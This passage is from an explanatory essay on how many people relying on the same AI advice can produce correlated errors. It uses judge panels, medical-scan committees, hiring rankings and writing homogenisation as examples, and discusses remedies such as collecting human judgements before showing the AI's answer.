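|---|---|---|
| No cases | 70% | 83.7% |
| A quarter of cases | 72.5% | 84.6% |
| Half of cases | 75% | 82.6% |
| All cases | 80% | 80% |

A little shared advice helps this panel, but a lot of it hurts unless the AI is accurate enough. A panel that copies an AI with more than 83.7% accuracy does better than the panel without it.

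The result also reverses if the judges already tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose in some share of cases all five give the same answer, right or wrong, because the same feature of the case sways them. The panel is right only 70% of the time in those cases. If they make up more than about 27% of the total, the panel without AI is right less than 80% of the time overall, and copying the AI makes it more accurate.

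Real judges share errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that three people judging the emotion in a video clip were all wrong 2.7 times as often as independent judges of the same accuracy would be. The ratio was the same for forecasters, but 39 for people labelling photographs. So the 83.7% panel is an ideal, and only experiments can show whether an AI makes a real group worse.

### Shared advice in diagnosis

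A shared AI can even make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 336 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital to classify 30 lung scans as cancerous or benign. They randomly assigned each trainee to have an AI's help during a training workshop, while classifying the scans, at both stages or at neither. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans. The researchers then grouped the trainees' answers into committees of three and took the majority answer as each committee's decision.

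| AI available | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Committee accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| While classifying only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

With AI available while they classified the scans, committees gained 12 points and individuals only 8. Without AI, many trainees had misread the same scans. When one trainee misread a scan, an average of 47 of the 83 others in the group did too. With AI, the average was 26. Trainees with AI made fewer mistakes overall, but that explains only part of the drop, because the averages would have been about 27 without AI and 20 with it if mistakes had been scattered randomly.

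The trainees also differed from the five judges in that, when the AI was wrong, those who had its help only while classifying disagreed with it two-thirds of the time.

Not all the results are reassuring. Committees whose members used AI only while classifying were no more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 83.3% of the time. Training with AI slightly widened the gap between real committees and independent ones, from 5.1 to 6.4 points, perhaps because trainees had learned to look for the same features. The committees existed only in the researchers' calculations, and experts may share fewer errors that an AI could correct.

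In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found the opposite for groups. AI advice made individuals more accurate, but their answers converged and they lost some of what the paper calls unique human knowledge, which is what people know and the AI doesn't. In simulations based on these experiments, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. Both results can be right, because the effect on a group depends on how alike people's errors were before the advice and how often people reject bad advice.

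Studies of medical image reading find that readers agree more and are more accurate when they use AI. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, AI raised agreement between readers from 26% to 72%, and raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 90.0% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Much of the new agreement must therefore have been on correct answers. But readers went along with the AI on 70% of the abnormalities it missed. If two readers did so independently, both would repeat a given miss about half the time (0.7^2), and the second reader would wrongly confirm the first reader's conclusion.

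Most experts in a group can also reject the same AI reading. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* found 86 cases where most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. That count leaves out any AI mistakes that most of them accepted.

Another danger is that people may not know they share a source. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a single authority that many people consult privately. A nurse who is undecided about a patient might ask two colleagues, each right 80% of the time. If they agree and their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. If both are repeating the same AI, the odds are still 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, though the nurse hears two matching opinions in both cases.

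### One ranking for several employers

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's crop if every farmer plants the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can do harm without any such shock, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

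In their model, two firms hire one person each. Each firm ranks the applicants, either with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

An invented example shows how both firms can lose. There are three applicants, one outstanding and two ordinary. Each firm's recruiters rank the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiters, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. A ranking that doesn't put this applicant first is equally likely to put them second or third.

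| | Chance that each firm hires the outstanding applicant | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 44% | 88% |
| One uses the algorithm | 50.5% for that firm, 40.5% for the other | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whether its rival uses recruiters (50.5% against 44%) or the algorithm (42.5% against 40.5%). Both therefore adopt it, and both end up worse off than when they used recruiters. If the algorithm misjudges the outstanding applicant, the second firm has no separate opinion to catch the mistake. Both firms would gain from adopting an algorithm that was right more than 76% of the time.

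Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this trap exists whenever two conditions hold. The firm that chooses second must do better with an independent ranking than with its rival's ranking when the two are equally accurate, and it must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The conditions hold in several standard models of ranking error but not all. In one model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another it can help.

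The losses they calculate are small. In one example the combined value of the two hires is about 4% lower, and in another, with three firms, each firm's expected value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Rejected applicants can lose much more. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a suitable applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will reject the applicant about 0.03% of the time (0.2^5). If they share one algorithm, that rises to 20%. The average quality of the people hired may hardly change, because somebody else gets each job.

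### Wording, ideas and opinions

Writers who use AI can lose variety in their wording, ideas or opinions, and these losses are not equally serious. It matters little if a thousand business emails use the same polite phrases, but wording matters more when it carries knowledge that the model lacks. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites a study in which Indian authors who wrote with an AI described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exoticized terms.

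The best-known experiment on ideas is by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write a very short story, gave some of them the option of starting ideas from GPT-4, and had 600 other people rate the results. Stories by writers who could request up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (suitability for readers and publishers) than stories by unaided writers.

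Writers who were offered AI ideas also wrote stories that were more alike than unaided writers did. On a 100-point scale, similarity was 0.87 points higher for writers offered one idea and 0.72 points higher for those offered up to five. Each increase is about a tenth of the range among unaided stories, so the effect is modest. Each rater read only six stories, which may be why individual stories could seem more novel even though the whole collection was less varied.

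Asking several different models may not restore the variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

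Answers to the same request are partly bound to be similar, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20 to 32% of pairs of answers containing different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for shared topic and format. But neither team compared the models with people. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 80.5% of the models' metaphors for time involved a river, which is also among the oldest human metaphors for time.

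The most serious risk may be that users' opinions converge. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the 1,506-person experiment in which a biased assistant shifted what people thought of social media. Separate judges confirmed that the assistant also changed the opinions participants expressed in their writing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that this happens because people who write with an AI stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ones it offers.

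A small shift matters more if everyone shifts the same way. If an assistant moved only 2 in every 100 people from one side of a question to the other, a majority of 51 to 49 would reverse. If people's assistants had different biases, the shifts might largely cancel out.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) extends the concern to reasoning. It argues that models favour common patterns and that people who rely on them come to think in those patterns too. That is plausible, but Doshi and Hauser studied one short story per person and Jakesch and colleagues one post, so neither experiment can show the effects of years of use.

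### The case for less variation

Variety in judgement is not always worth keeping. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be identical. If two defendants commit the same crime in the same circumstances and one gets a much longer sentence because they had different judges, the sentences are unjust even if the average sentence is right.

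The argument is strongest where one person decides each case. Independent errors can cancel out in a panel, but a patient who sees one doctor has no other doctors to outvote a mistake. If each of the five judges decided cases alone, following the AI would raise their accuracy from 70% to 80%.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a term in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest. Lay people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88% of the time, and different models kept giving the same answer. A court that used a model to fill a gap in a contract could therefore be more accurate and more consistent.

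The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual. That was still better than every group of people. But because the models tend to agree with each other, a company with an unusual contract could get the same wrong answer in every court that used a model. Human judges would be wrong more often, but less predictably.

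Whether agreement is an improvement depends on what people disagreed about. Agreeing on what an output of 0.18 means removes an error. When nurses estimate a patient's risk differently, some of the difference is noise, but some may reflect knowledge that only one of them has. Agreeing on when to call the doctor can remove a reasonable difference in values.

Patients may still object to that last difference, since the nurse on duty is a matter of luck. A single threshold would remove the luck but ignore that some patients mind needless treatment more than others. If nurses use each patient's own threshold, they will reach the same decision about the same patient, and can properly reach different decisions about two patients with the same risk.

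### Whether comprehension testing adds to the effect

Comprehension tests aim to give all users the same reading, as they should when the output is a calibrated probability. *Is a score enough?* argues that without clear guidance, radiologists will interpret the same AI score differently. One might think a score of 2 or 3 usually warrants a biopsy, while another might not. Testing radiologists on what the score means would reduce this confusion, but a test that marked "biopsy" as the correct answer would also reduce any reasonable disagreement about when a biopsy is worthwhile.

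Revising a display in response to tests can also make nurses less likely to raise a concern that no test question covers, and this can affect a group more than any one nurse. Suppose that with the original ward display, 30% of nurses would think to doubt the score for a patient who has just had surgery. If five nurses see the patient and think independently, the chance that at least one raises the doubt is 83% (1 − 0.7^5). If revisions to the display cut the 30% to 10%, that chance falls to 41% (1 − 0.9^5). Most nurses would miss the problem with either display, so a test of individual nurses could easily overlook the change.

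These percentages are invented, and clearer displays might just as easily free nurses to think about other things. Designers could check which happens by asking nurses an open question, such as "What would make you doubt this figure?", before and after each revision and counting how many different answers the group gives. They could also compare the decisions of nurses who read the figure correctly in both versions. If their decisions become more alike, the cause is something other than corrected misreading.

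### Keeping judgements independent

One remedy is to give users different outputs. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) simulates groups of 60 people who judge a claim one after another, each seeing the earlier judgements. If everyone gets the same AI signal and thinks it more reliable than their own impression, the group ends up only as accurate as the AI. If each person gets a different signal, the group never does worse than with no AI, and it becomes nearly always right as people give the signals more weight.

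That result needs signals that fail on different cases. Jiang and colleagues' findings give reason to doubt that a hospital could get such signals just by buying several language models. Rewording the prompt may not be enough either, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that it made models' answers more varied by several measures but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

Showing one person several AI opinions has mixed results. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), advice from three AIs improved people's accuracy in most cases, even when the AIs disagreed. But a nearly even split among five AIs left people uncertain and undermined their decisions.

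A risk display leaves less room for variety. If the best estimate of a patient's risk is 0.18, showing some nurses a different figure would mislead them. But the screen could vary which facts it puts first, so that one nurse starts with the patient's breathing rate and another with the recent surgery. That might preserve some variety in what nurses notice, though it would make the display harder to learn.

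The other main remedy is to collect people's judgements before they see the AI's. Answering first can protect an individual's reasoning, but a group benefits only if somebody uses the first answers. In the five-judge example, a panel of four unaided judges and the AI, with one vote each, would be right 86.3% of the time, more often than either five unaided judges or five who copy the AI. This works because the AI adds an opinion without changing anyone else's. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* offers some support, because when a language model missed the correct diagnosis altogether, individual physicians named it in 30 to 38% of cases, depending on the model.

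In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a version that needs fewer people. One person and the AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. With the accuracies in the five-judge example, this method would be right 82.6% of the time and use an average of 1.38 people per case.

Berger and colleagues applied the method to ten existing datasets, including ones on skin cancer, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the method needed a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, and the people who received advice had no second person to help them.

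The method did about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong and about 10 points better when it was right. At those rates, it helps overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. When the AI wrongly disagreed with the first person, the second person agreed with the AI 53% of the time, without having seen its answer. The AI and the second person probably found the same cases hard, so separate judgements don't guarantee independent errors. The method also accepts every case in which the first person and the AI agree, even when both are wrong. A hospital could estimate how often that happens by sending a random sample of the agreed cases to a second reader.
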